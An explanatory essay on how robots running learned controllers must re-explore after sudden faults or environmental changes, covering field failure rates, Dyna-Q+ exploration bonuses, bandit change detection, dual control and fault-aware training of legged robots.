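# Robots that must re-explore after sudden component failure or environmental change

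## What breaks, what changes, and the basic terms

Robots that work outside the laboratory for months or years wear out, break, and encounter conditions their makers did not prepare them for. Many of them, especially walking robots, now move using skills that software learned through trial and error, usually in simulation. When a motor fails or a floor gives way, some of what the software learned is no longer true. Re-exploration means trying actions again after such a change to find out what they do now. The subject lies between reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trying actions and receiving scores, and reliability engineering, which measures how and how often machines fail.

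A four-legged robot is crossing rough ground when a gear breaks in one knee and the joint locks in mid-stride. The software controlling the robot is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a score for the results. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg robot. Fifty times a second, the policy reads the joint angles, the tilt and rotation of the body, the height of the ground near the feet and its own last command. It then outputs a target angle for each joint and a stepping rate.

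With the knee jammed, a command that used to fold the leg and swing it forward now leaves the leg stiff, and the foot catches. The robot's dynamics, meaning the way it and its surroundings respond to each action, have changed. The moment the gear broke is called the changepoint. Some agents have a dynamics model, a learned model that predicts the result of each action, and after the jam its predictions about that leg are wrong. Kyon's policy has no separate dynamics model. Whatever it learned about knees is stored in the network's weights, where nobody can look it up.

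Engineers call the score the reward. Gravina and colleagues give up to 2 points for matching the commanded walking speed and up to 1.2 for the commanded turn. They subtract small amounts for motor effort and jerky commands, and a full point when the body strikes the ground. The agent learned to earn these points through simulation training, which means practising in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage. At a random instant in a simulated run, the team weakened a motor by multiplying its torque by a factor between zero and one, and the policy had to keep walking. A motor at zero lets its joint swing loose, whereas a jammed gear holds the joint rigid. The literature lists these as separate faults, and training with weakened motors does not give a policy practice with locked joints.

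Now take a tracked robot that has driven into a collapsed building through a gap under a slab. Behind it more concrete comes down and fills the gap. The motors, tracks and sensors all work as they did an hour ago. What has become false is the robot's map of the way out, and with it every prediction of the form "reverse nine metres and arrive at the street". To get home, if it can get home at all, the robot has to do things whose results it cannot foresee, such as nosing into a side passage or leaning on a loose block to see whether it shifts. This is exploration: taking an action to learn its outcome, and not because the agent expects it to work best. (Leaning on the wrong block may also bury the robot.)

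### Kinds of change

A jammed knee is a fault in the robot's body, and a passage blocked by rubble is a change in its surroundings. The difference matters for repair, but reinforcement learning usually represents both in the same way. In the usual formulation, the world has a set of states, the agent has a set of actions, and a function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The jammed knee and the blocked passage both alter p. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of learning in changing environments, lets every part of the formulation vary with time and uses the word "scope" for the set of parts that do. For example, a flooded camera changes what the agent observes, a seized gripper removes actions, and new orders from an operator change the reward.

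The effect of a fault depends on which parts of the robot still work. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to handle several kinds of leg failure. If one leg fails, the robot has to shift its load onto the other three and change its gait. If both hind legs fail, it has to drag its body along the ground. Dragging also makes the robot's estimate of its own speed unreliable, because the usual method makes assumptions about which feet are touching the ground. Turrisi and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate speed. They also trained a third to work out from recent sensor readings which legs had failed.

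Environmental changes are often mundane. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot finished all six of its runs, each more than an hour long, but needed a person's help in two. In one, somebody had left a road cone in its path, in a zone where the team had switched off obstacle avoidance to keep the robot out of the road. In the other, a parked truck blocked the course, and the only way round it led into oncoming traffic. Both times the robot and street were undamaged, but the course no longer matched the one the team had planned for.

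Speed of change is a separate matter from its place, and here the review by Khetarpal and colleagues supplies exact definitions. Write f(i, t) for any part of the problem, with i its input and t the time. Abrupt change is piecewise: one function f₀ holds until time t₁, a different function f₁ holds from t₁ until t₂, and so on, and the times t₁, t₂ and their successors are the changepoints. Gradual change obeys a speed limit. For any input and any two times t and t′,

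|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C |t − t′|

where C is a constant that does not depend on time. A jump breaks this limit however large C is. The practical difference is that under slow drift yesterday's knowledge is still nearly right this morning, whereas a jump can make it badly wrong within one step.

Heat and wear are the common sources of drift. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) describes a game-playing robot that made noticeably more hardware errors after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous running. Robot hands wear out faster than most parts. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, a Chinese press report on the short working life of humanoid robots, Peng Haibin (2026) quotes a development chief at the warehouse-robot firm Geek+, who says leading makers' hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000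 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand would last about one to two months. Another company told Peng that some hands it had bought broke after about fifty lifts of 5 kg. The supplier called that case unrepresentative and said its own load tests ran to as many as a million cycles. In practice, gradual drift can end in sudden failure, as when a tendon or gear drifts for weeks and then snaps.

Whether a change is permanent depends on who can reach the robot. Carlson's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), classified 44 failures of search-and-rescue and military robots. In two of its studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures without leaving the field. In another study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody had made the repair. Both figures depend on a technician being nearby. Thierauf and Scheutz, who studied the underwater vehicle Sentry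 in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, object to that assumption because nobody can walk over to a machine on the seabed. Similarly, a thrown track that could be fixed quickly in a workshop is permanent damage inside a void that no person can enter. Sometimes even a team on dry land loses a robot for the rest of the mission. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a field campaign for robot teams meant for the Moon, in which a scout robot named Dodo took water damage within the first two days and the team lost its automatic rock detection as a result.

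People also cause changes, and sometimes a rule solves the problem without the robot having to learn anything. On one dive, the Sentry crew had a methane sensor mounted on the vehicle's recovery hook. The sensor added drag on one side, the vehicle became hard to control above 0.6 metres per second, and its survey lines wandered. The crew limited the vehicle's speed on later dives.

Khetarpal and colleagues also ask what drives a change, and in particular whether the agent's own actions do. A gear that fails from old age would have failed whatever the robot did that minute. But if a slab slips because the robot leaned on it, the robot's experiments are altering the thing it is trying to learn about. Khetarpal and colleagues also offer a second description, in which the laws of the world never change and a broken gear is part of the present state that the agent cannot see directly. The two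 descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The second explains why Kyon's policy receives a stretch of recent sensor history, from which the network can infer a fault that no single reading reveals.

### How often robots fail

Engineers still cite reliability figures for ground robots that are more than twenty years old. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The mean time between failures, the average running time from one failure to the next, was 8 hours. Availability, the share of time in which a robot is fit for use, was below 50%. Among the field robots, the platform (the vehicle, as opposed to its software or radio) accounted for 42% of failures and the control system for 29%.

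*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the records to 15 robots and three years. Reliability had improved somewhat, to 24 hours between failures and 54% availability, and the control system was now the most common source of failure, at 32%. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, including the search of the World Trade Center site and eight military field tests, and found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. One of the older military studies recorded 35 failures in 32 days. The main source of failure varied between studies. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects, caused half the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54% in another. Carlson's thesis adds that such figures depend on what is counted as a failure, which is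 also true of every number below.

These machines are about two decades older than learned controllers like Kyon's, so newer counts matter. The closest to one comes from indoor work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots packed phones and did similar handling work for a day, 660 robot-hours in all, and met 30 faults. That is one fault per 22 robot-hours, close to the 2004 rate, but 19 of the 30 began in a computer or the network. Only nine began in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors, or one per 73 robot-hours. The hardware faults lasted a median of 8 minutes, though one lasted 72, and all the faults together took up 1.3% of the fleet's time. Operators stood beside the robots throughout, which helps explain why the faults did so little harm.

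The Sentry records cover far more time. Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed 445 dives, about 5,400 hours, and found some departure from the plan in 192 of them, or one affected dive for every 28 hours under water. Only 24 dives ended early, one per 225 hours. Two language models first sorted the dive reports, but they agreed on only 68% of the finer classifications, so the researchers settled the rest by hand. The count of aborted dives is more reliable, since an aborted dive is hard to misread. Most of the faults were intermittent, but more than one in five were constant, typically a dead actuator or a permanently lost sensor.

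Outdoor ground robots can now perform very well on familiar routes. The robot in *ALFRED* (2026) completed all 528 traversals in a year of monthly forest surveys, though its battery degraded during that time. The legged robots in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) walked autonomously for more than 80% of the distance they covered, and most human interventions lasted under 20 seconds. Figure reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its humanoid robots ran for over 1,250 hours in a car factory with "minimal hardware failures". The company names the forearm as the part that failed most but gives no failure count, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

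A Ukrainian officer in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Russian drones and rough terrain cause some of these failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often the robots break on their own. Better evidence of breakdowns comes from a ground-robot commander in Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*, who complains that many platforms pass controlled trials and then fail on their first real mission, with overheated electronics and weak components.

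A collapsed building, with its dust, water and broken footing, is closer to the second setting than to a forest path that the robot surveys every month. None of the recent work measures the time between failures of tracked rescue robots, so the old range of 6 to 20 hours is still the closest available estimate. It is probably too low for current hardware, but nobody has measured by how much.

### The odds over a two-hour search

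A mean of 8 hours between failures does not promise eight quiet hours. Suppose that the chance of a failure in the next minute is always the same, however long the robot has been running. Reliability engineers call this a constant hazard rate, and Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, assume it when they estimate whether teams of robots could finish a mission on Mars. The rate is then one failure per 8 hours, and the chance of running for t hours without a failure shrinks exponentially, as e^(−t/8). For a two-hour search the chance of at least one failure is

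1 − e^(−2/8) = 1 − 0.78 = 0.22

or about 22%. Over a full eight hours it is 63%. With a mean of 6 hours the two-hour figure rises to 28%, and with the 24 hours of the 2004 follow-up it drops to 8%. For comparison, Stancliff and colleagues gave their imaginary Mars robots parts with mean lives of 30,000 to 50,000 hours, and the chance of a breakdown in a six-hour day came to less than 0.03%. Space agencies pay heavily for reliability of that order.

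The constant failure rate is a simplifying assumption. The tabletop robot's errors rose after five and a half hours of work, and platforms that fail on their first mission suggest a high rate at the start. Carlson and colleagues warned in 2004 that times between failures varied so widely that their averages could not reliably predict future failures. The 22% is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate for planning, too rough to predict whether a particular robot will fail on a particular day.

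It also counts all kinds of failures, many of which don't change the robot's dynamics. After a crashed program restarts, for example, the tracks grip as before and the robot has nothing to relearn. If platform failures make up 42% of the total here, the chance of one in those two hours is about 10%. That figure is rough, because it combines a share for field robots with a mean for all 13 machines, and some platform failures leave the robot unable to move. It also excludes any changes to the building during those two hours.

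## Why an agent has to explore again after a change

Suppose a platform failure occurs twenty minutes into the search of the rubble, and the tracked robot's right motor loses half its power. A command to drive straight ahead now turns the robot to the right. Because the robot was using the motor, the fault affects its next movement and can be discovered without a separate experiment.

Other changes are much harder to notice. Earlier that morning the robot tried a ramp, slid back on wet plaster and recorded the ramp as impassable. By noon the plaster has dried, but the robot still takes the long way round. Its dynamics model predicts those trips accurately, so the prediction residual, the gap between the predicted and measured results, stays close to zero. The robot can only discover that its record is out of date by trying the ramp again.

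An agent gets data only about the actions it takes. An overestimate tends to be corrected, because the agent chooses the action, does worse than expected and lowers the estimate. An underestimate can last for the rest of the robot's life, because the agent avoids the action and collects no data that could raise the estimate. A change that makes the current action worse leaves the agent with an overestimate, but a change that improves an abandoned action leaves it with an underestimate, which it can correct only by exploring.

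Even a machine that is wearing out can improve, because some faults are intermittent, as most were in the Sentry dive records. A walking robot that has learned to limp around a loose connector may go on limping after the connector makes contact again, because the limp uses that motor too little to show that it works. The same can happen when a technician repairs the leg and nobody updates the software.

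### Two mazes

In the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* of their standard introduction to reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use a small maze for each case. Their agent, Dyna-Q, keeps two tables. One estimates the reward that each move from each square will eventually bring. The other is a simple dynamics model that stores what happened the last time the agent made that move. After every real move, the agent replays some remembered moves and adjusts its estimates, which they call planning. It usually takes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

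In Sutton and Barto's blocking maze, a wall stands between the start and the goal, with an opening on the right. After 1,000 moves, that opening is closed and a longer route is opened on the left. The agent walks to the old opening, fails to get through and corrects its model. It then wanders behind the wall, earning no reward, until it finds the new opening. The agent has to explore even after detecting the change, because hitting the wall showed it that the old route was closed but not where the new one was.

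The shortcut maze starts with an opening on the left. After 3,000 moves, a nearer one appears on the right, and the old route stays open. Dyna-Q never switches to the new route. Its model contains no opening on the right, so more planning makes it less likely to explore there. Occasional random moves don't help much. With four directions and one random move in ten, the chance of any particular wrong move is one in 40. If the new opening is five squares in the wrong direction, the chance of making five such moves in a row is about one in 100 million.

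Sutton and Barto's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a clock for every move in every square. If the model predicts reward r for a move and the agent last tried it τ steps ago, the agent plans as though the reward were

r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. The longer the agent has neglected a move, the more likely it is that the model's entry has gone stale, and the larger the bonus becomes. The bonus exists only in rehearsal, and the agent receives no real reward for making the test. But because it enters the planning, a neglected move at the far end of the maze raises the estimated value of every square on the way there. The agent can then set out on a long walk to make a single test, which random moves almost never achieve. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Its lead over Dyna-Q had shrunk slightly while the maze was still unchanged, probably because it was paying for tests that found nothing.

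Much larger agents show the same pattern as those in these toy mazes. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in small grid worlds with lava on the floor and then changed what the lava did. One agent, Dreamer, learns a neural-network world model and practises inside it. When safe lava became harmful, Dreamer adapted fully. When harmful lava became safe, opening a shortcut, Dreamer never found it, though Balloch's own agent, which learned explicit rules, did. Balloch averaged over only three runs, which is too few to rank the agents by speed. In a separate comparison of exploration methods on a similar shortcut, some methods found it and rose above their earlier scores, and others never did.

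### How often to test

For example, a robot may have two gaits. Gait A earns 1.0 per step and gait B earns 0.6, so the robot uses A, and each step spent testing B loses 0.4. About once in 10,000 steps, something changes and B starts to earn 1.4. If there is no measurement noise, one trial of B is then enough to reveal the change.

Suppose the robot tries B every N steps. Each trial that finds no change costs 0.4, or 0.4/N a step on average. When B does improve, the robot finds out after N/2 steps on average and loses 0.4 for each step of delay. As this happens once in 10,000 steps, the delay costs about (N/2)(0.4/10,000) a step. The total loss per step is

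L(N) = 0.4/N + 0.4N/20,000

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at N = √20,000, or about 141.

| Steps between tests | Lost to trials | Lost to delay | Total loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0400 | 0.0002 | 0.0402 |
| 50 | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |
| 141 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0057 |
| 400 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 | 0.0090 |
| 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0400 | 0.0402 |

An agent that never tests loses nothing until B improves and 0.4 a step from then on, about seventy times the best tester's loss. (The sum treats each improvement as the start of a new round, in which the better gait takes A's place and some other abandoned gait takes B's.)

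A bad guess about how often a robot's abandoned options improve also adds fairly little to the loss, which is useful because hardly anybody knows that rate. If a trial loses c, an improvement gains g per step, and improvements arrive at a rate of λ per step, the best interval between trials is √(2c/(λg)) and the loss is √(2cgλ). An engineer who misjudges λ by a factor of eight sets an interval about 2.8 times too long or too short, and loses about 60% more than necessary.

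Real trials are noisy, so the robot may have to walk in gait B for a while before the difference shows. If a test takes 25 steps instead of one, the best interval grows fivefold to about 700 steps, and the loss grows fivefold to 0.028, still far below 0.4. The calculation also assumes that a bad trial only loses reward. If a trial can wreck the robot, exploring forever will eventually destroy it, as has been proved mathematically.

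The Dyna-Q+ bonus also produces regular tests, but not at the best intervals. If we ignore the bonus on A, the agent returns to B once κ√τ exceeds the 0.4 it would give up, so κ = 0.034 gives a test about every 141 steps. With the same κ, it would test a gait only 0.1 worse than A about every 9 steps, but the best interval for the same possible gain is about 71. Sutton and Barto present the bonus as a simple heuristic and doubt that a perfect and practical solution exists.

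The two-gait problem is a case of what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit, a choice among several options with unknown payouts. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest plausible value given the data so far. In a fixed world it correctly tests poor options less and less. The number of tests grows only as the logarithm of time, so the waits between them lengthen roughly in proportion to how long the robot has been running. According to the analysis in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025), collecting enough samples of a neglected option this way can take about as long as the whole run. The usual fix is to force some tests. For example, the algorithm in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) adds regular trials of every option to UCB's choices.

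No algorithm can avoid this loss entirely. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) proves that, over T steps with K options and S stretches between changes, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to √(SKT). Per step, this bound rises with the square root of the rate of change, S/T, as the loss does with the two gaits.

### Probing in control engineering

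Control engineers have known a version of this problem since about 1960, when the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described what he called dual control. A command steers a machine, and the machine's response also shows how it now behaves. The best command for steering often reveals little about that behavior. An ideal dual controller weighs the immediate drawbacks of each probing movement against the later value of the knowledge gained. Engineers can compute such a controller only for very small problems, such as the one with two gaits.

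Steady operation also makes it hard to work out what has changed, even when the change itself is obvious. Take an underwater vehicle moving in a straight line. If u is the thruster command, v the speed and m the mass, a simple model of the acceleration a is

m a = k u − d v

where k is the strength of the thruster and d is the drag. At a steady speed a is zero, so v = ku/d, and the measurements depend only on the ratio of k to d. Say the vehicle slows from 1.0 to 0.8 metres per second under the same command. The thruster may have dropped to 80% of its strength, or a piece of fishing net may have raised the drag by 25%. A week of steady cruising would not separate the two explanations.

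Cutting the thruster for a few seconds would. With u at zero the thruster no longer matters, and the speed falls at a rate set by d/m. With a mass of 400 kg and a normal drag of 40 newtons per metre per second, the vehicle loses half its speed in 6.9 seconds. If it is trailing a net, it takes 5.5. (The Sentry crew did not need such a test for their methane sensor, since they had mounted it themselves.)

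The technical condition is persistent excitation. Write φₜ for the pair of measurements (uₜ, vₜ). The command signal is persistently exciting if there are a window length W and a constant α > 0 such that, over every window of W steps,

Σ φₜφₜᵀ ⪰ αI

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the measurements have to vary in every direction, and keep doing so. During a steady cruise every φₜ is the same pair, the sum carries information along one line only, and the condition fails. A good controller makes this worse, because its job is to hold the speed constant. The robot therefore has to disturb its own smooth running from time to time, or wait for the world to disturb it.

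### Agents that never stop learning

The choice between the two gaits is never final, because sooner or later the abandoned one improves. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) builds its definition on that property. It starts with a set of base behaviours, such as every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network. Any learning agent can be described as switching between base behaviours as it gains experience. Some agents eventually settle, acting exactly like one base behaviour from then on, while others never do. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best available agents never settle, which Abel and colleagues shorten to "the best agents never stop learning".

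To illustrate, Abel and colleagues ran two versions of a standard learning algorithm in a set of ten grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step there is a 0.001 chance that the current world gives way to another without notice. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other adjusted them less and less until it stopped. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more, a result they call unsurprising. Both versions took a random action 15% of the time, so the experiment supports continued learning but doesn't show how much an agent should explore.

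Abel and colleagues prove that the definition also depends on the choice of base behaviours. If the base behaviours are gait A and gait B, the best robot keeps switching between them forever and the problem is continual. If a third base behaviour is added, "try B every 141 steps and use whichever gait did better", a robot that follows this rule explores forever without ever switching base behaviour. Abel and colleagues reply that memory and computing power limit the choice in practice, so it is not arbitrary. That is fair, but the choice still matters for a robot, because a policy that adapts to a fault from recent sensor readings, with its weights frozen, may have nothing left to learn in their sense.

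Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use the definition to argue that software should go on learning after release when the world is too complex for it to have an optimal policy, it still receives a score in use, and that score can be trusted. They accept that a fixed policy is enough where the agent has solved the problem, as a checkers program has. Their examples of success are commercial. The Cursor code editor retrains its suggestion model every couple of hours, which raised the acceptance rate by 28%, and Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders brought in over $30 million a year. Mistakes are more serious for a robot, which can break a leg with one bad step, than for a code editor, whose user can dismiss a bad suggestion. Their evidence closest to robotics is a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The fixed policy failed and the learner kept going, but the agent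 can notice the effects of rust, so the pendulum does not test the search for hidden improvements.

Behdin and colleagues also concede that many robots have no reliable performance score. A robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in the factory but very little in a home, and a failing sensor can corrupt the little it gets there. The lack of a reliable score is probably the larger obstacle for a robot in rubble, because it can measure how far it moved but often not whether the trip was useful.

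*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent with limited computing power may need to keep adapting even if its environment never changes. For example, a robot whose memory is too small for a whole building may do best by relearning each floor when it gets there.

### Rewarding the agent for surprise

In 2022 a group in Linz tried to make agents explore because something had changed. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a network that predicts the next observation and another that predicts the next reward. Prediction errors became part of the score:

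total reward = α × (observation error) + β × (reward error) + (1 − α − β) × (task reward)

After a change, the agent's prediction errors jump, and it is rewarded for going where its predictions fail. As the networks learn the new conditions, the errors shrink and the agent returns to its task. A flickering screen could keep the agent watching for ever, because the flicker is unpredictable. To reduce that risk, another network learns to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, which pushes the system to ignore whatever the agent's actions do not affect.

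Steinparz and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated field of coloured items, where green items earned a point and red ones lost a point. Each experiment lasted two million steps, with five random starts. In the hardest version, the colours of the items and the background changed every 500,000 steps. The base algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a policy in small steps using only fresh experience. Plain PPO's performance collapsed after the colours changed, although it recovered at once when the old colours returned. The curious version, with α at 0.85 and β at zero, also adapted to the new colours. In a pole-balancing task, the team doubled the cart's mass and the pole's length and reversed the controls. Plain PPO could not recover, but the curious version did, with α and β both at 0.15.

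The reported p-values, such as 3 × 10⁻¹² for the colour change, overstate the certainty because the team treated many successive readings from a handful of runs as independent. The weights also had to be set for each task, since the agent hardly explores if α is too low and does nothing else if it is too high. The method gave no benefit when rewards changed gradually, because plain PPO already coped. The time scale is also long, as 500,000 steps would take nearly three hours at Kyon's rate of fifty commands a second.

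Reactive Exploration responds only to changes the agent encounters, because prediction errors arise only where the agent goes. In the tests described above, the change affected what the agent was already doing, so the error appeared at once. A shortcut that opens in a corner the agent never visits produces no error, so the bonus would not send the agent there. The agent still needs the Dyna-Q+ clock to find such changes.

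Few people have followed this up directly. Three years later *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) counted Reactive Exploration among "very few prior works" on directed exploration with PPO in changing environments, and left it out of its own comparisons because its computing needs were so different. Recent work has gone back towards the clock. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, let old knowledge fade. At each training step the method picks states at random, whether or not the agent has visited them lately, and moves their estimated values a small fraction η towards a baseline b:

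Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb

With a high baseline, the estimated values of neglected actions slowly rise. If gait B's estimate is 0.6, the baseline is 1.5 and η is 0.001, B's estimate passes A's 1.0 after about 590 steps and the agent tries B again. The method needs no change detector or separate dynamics model. It improved on its base algorithms in all six changing environments, although plain PPO scored highest in three of them. But Störck and colleagues tried the high baseline only in three environments that never change, so there is still no direct test of whether it finds an action that improves late.

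### Where the argument fails

A robot may not need to explore after a change if someone tells it what changed. An operator who fits a heavier gripper can enter the new weight, and a technician who replaces a knee can tell the software to go back to its old gait. If the robot is told only when a change happens, it doesn't have to detect the change but may still have to explore. Steinparz and colleagues also tested DQN, an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience, and it broke down whenever the rewards changed. It recovered from an abrupt reversal when they restarted its random exploration at the exact moment of each change and shrank the store.

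Exploration can also be a waste of time if the robot will soon be repaired. Suppose a damaged robot can still score 0.6 points a minute, and ten minutes of practice, during which it scores only 0.2 a minute, would raise that to 0.9. The robot loses 4 points during practice and then gains an extra 0.3 a minute, so it breaks even about 23 minutes after it starts. In the fleet of phone-packing robots, hardware faults lasted a median of eight minutes, so those robots should wait for the operator. A vehicle on the seabed with six hours left to run should practise if it can do so safely.

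A robot also doesn't need to explore widely if it already knows the useful alternatives. Turrisi and colleagues trained their Go2 robot with failed legs in advance, and a network infers from recent readings which legs have failed. The robot may need a few movements to recognise the failure, but it doesn't have to search for a new gait. Sensors can also reduce the need to explore. The agents in Sutton and Barto's mazes learn about a square only by stepping on it, whereas a robot with a laser scanner may see a new gap in a wall from ten metres away. It usually still has to drive on plaster to find out whether the plaster will hold its weight.

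Finally, some patterns of change make regular testing unnecessary. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) lists two. In one, all the options change at the same moment, so a change in the current gait's performance is a signal to test the others. In the other, options can only get worse. Plain wear fits the second pattern well, since worn gears do not recover, and a robot that faced only wear could just monitor its current gait. Loose connectors, drying plaster and unannounced repairs do not fit it, because they can also make a gait better.

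## Preparing the robot before it is deployed

Turrisi and colleagues' Go2 could skip the search for a new gait because it had already practised with failed legs. A designer must first decide how much of this practice to give a robot in advance, and which changes to leave for it to learn about in service. Retraining a network on the robot takes minutes or longer, but the robot can fall over much faster. If its weight sits 30 cm above its feet and it begins to topple from a lean of 2 degrees, it reaches 20 degrees in about half a second. The robot therefore needs to have a response ready for any fault that upsets its balance. But nobody can list every fault, and preparing for many of them takes computing time and sometimes reduces performance.

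### Spare parts and modular bodies

The simplest preparation is to give the robot a second copy of a part. If a motor has a 10% chance of failing during a job, two motors that fail independently have a 1% chance of both failing. Dust and water tend to reach both motors at once, so the real chance is higher. The second motor also adds weight that the robot has to carry.

In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built robots from self-contained modules. Each module is a pair of 24 cm rods joined at a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a computer. Three to five modules bolted together can run outdoors, and a single module can roll over concrete but not grass. Using more modules makes it more likely that part of the robot will fail, but much less likely that all of it will. If each of five modules independently has a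 5% chance of failing during a job, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails and about a three in ten million chance that all five do.

To control this hardware, Yu and colleagues first obtained expert policies for a set of amputations, then trained one policy to imitate them all. On the intact four-legged robot, the combined policy was about 5% faster than the original, and it kept the robot moving after amputations that were not in the training set. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes a severed leg rolling back to the others. It cannot reattach itself, because machine screws hold the modules together and a person has to turn them. In the experiments, a remote computer also ran the policy over WiFi. This would work poorly under concrete, but Yu and colleagues expect the walking policy to fit on a module's own processor.

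### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training in many simulations with varied masses, frictions and bodies, so that the policy tolerates variation. The training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

where ξ is one set of physical conditions, p is the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and R is the total reward that the policy earns under those conditions.

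The engineer's main decision is how wide to make p. For the 68 kg Kyon, Gravina and colleagues varied motor stiffness by 20% either way, ground friction from 0.4 to 1.0, and torso mass from 5 kg below normal to 10 kg above. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used much wider ranges for the 15.7 kg Go2: motor strength from 50% to 150% of normal, friction from 0.05 (slicker than most ice) to 2.0, and up to 7 kg of extra load, nearly half the robot's weight.

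A policy that cannot detect which conditions it is in has to compromise between them. Suppose a joint needs a torque of 10 newton-metres, and the motor is equally likely to deliver all of the commanded torque or half of it. The single command with the smallest average squared error is 12. A healthy motor then delivers 20% too much torque, and a weak one delivers 40% too little. A policy that can distinguish the two motors commands 10 for the healthy one and 20 for the weak one, so the joint gets the torque it needs in both cases.

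A very short memory can be enough to tell them apart. Gravina and colleagues tested their network with one to seven successive sensor readings. Most of the improvement came from adding the second reading, probably because two readings allow a comparison between a command and the movement that followed. They chose three, which cover 0.06 seconds. Training began with the faulty motor at 25% of its torque, and the simulator weakened it further only after the robot had kept to its commanded speed. The real Kyon robot then walked on a flat floor after its left hind knee lost power. It was tested on stairs and ramps only in simulation.

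In that training, every fault lasted until the end of the simulated run. The policy was therefore never trained to handle a joint recovering, although most of the faults in the Sentry records were intermittent. Engineers could fix this with little effort by letting some simulated faults clear up.

Training one policy for many robots can also make it perform worse on each of them. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one policy for twelve humanoid robots earned about 85% of the reward that specialist policies earned on their own robots. After further training on each robot, it earned about 10% more than the specialists. Broad training gave the policy a very good starting point, but retraining it on a known body still improved it considerably.

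### Estimating the health of each joint

Another way to avoid the compromise is to give the policy an explicit estimate of what is wrong. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, describe a robot's condition with one number per joint, from 1 for a healthy joint down to 0 for a disabled one. The simulator multiplies each command by the joint's number. A second network, HealthNet, learns to estimate these numbers from the last ten commands and sensor readings by training in simulation, where the true values are available. On the robot, the policy receives the estimates together with its usual readings and can shift work from weak joints to strong ones.

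Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on robots with various weakened joints, averaging over three training runs. The first had trained only on healthy robots, the second on robots with the same kinds of fault but without a health estimate, and the third on robots with those faults and with a health estimate.

| Task | Healthy training | Training with faults | Faults and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
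| Go2, flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer (success) | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Practising with faults helped surprisingly little without the estimate. But the policy trained this way also had no history of recent readings, so the experiment does not show how much of the full method's advantage came from the explicit estimate and how much from having any memory at all. A policy that received one overall health score instead of a score per joint kept only 82% of the full method's performance.

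The study used only simulation, with a crude model of faults. For the legged robots, the simulator represented a fault by reducing the commanded change in joint angle. When that change is reduced to zero, the joint still holds its standing angle at full strength, which is closer to a jammed knee than to a dead motor. Zhang and colleagues leave real hardware, locked joints and delayed responses to future work.

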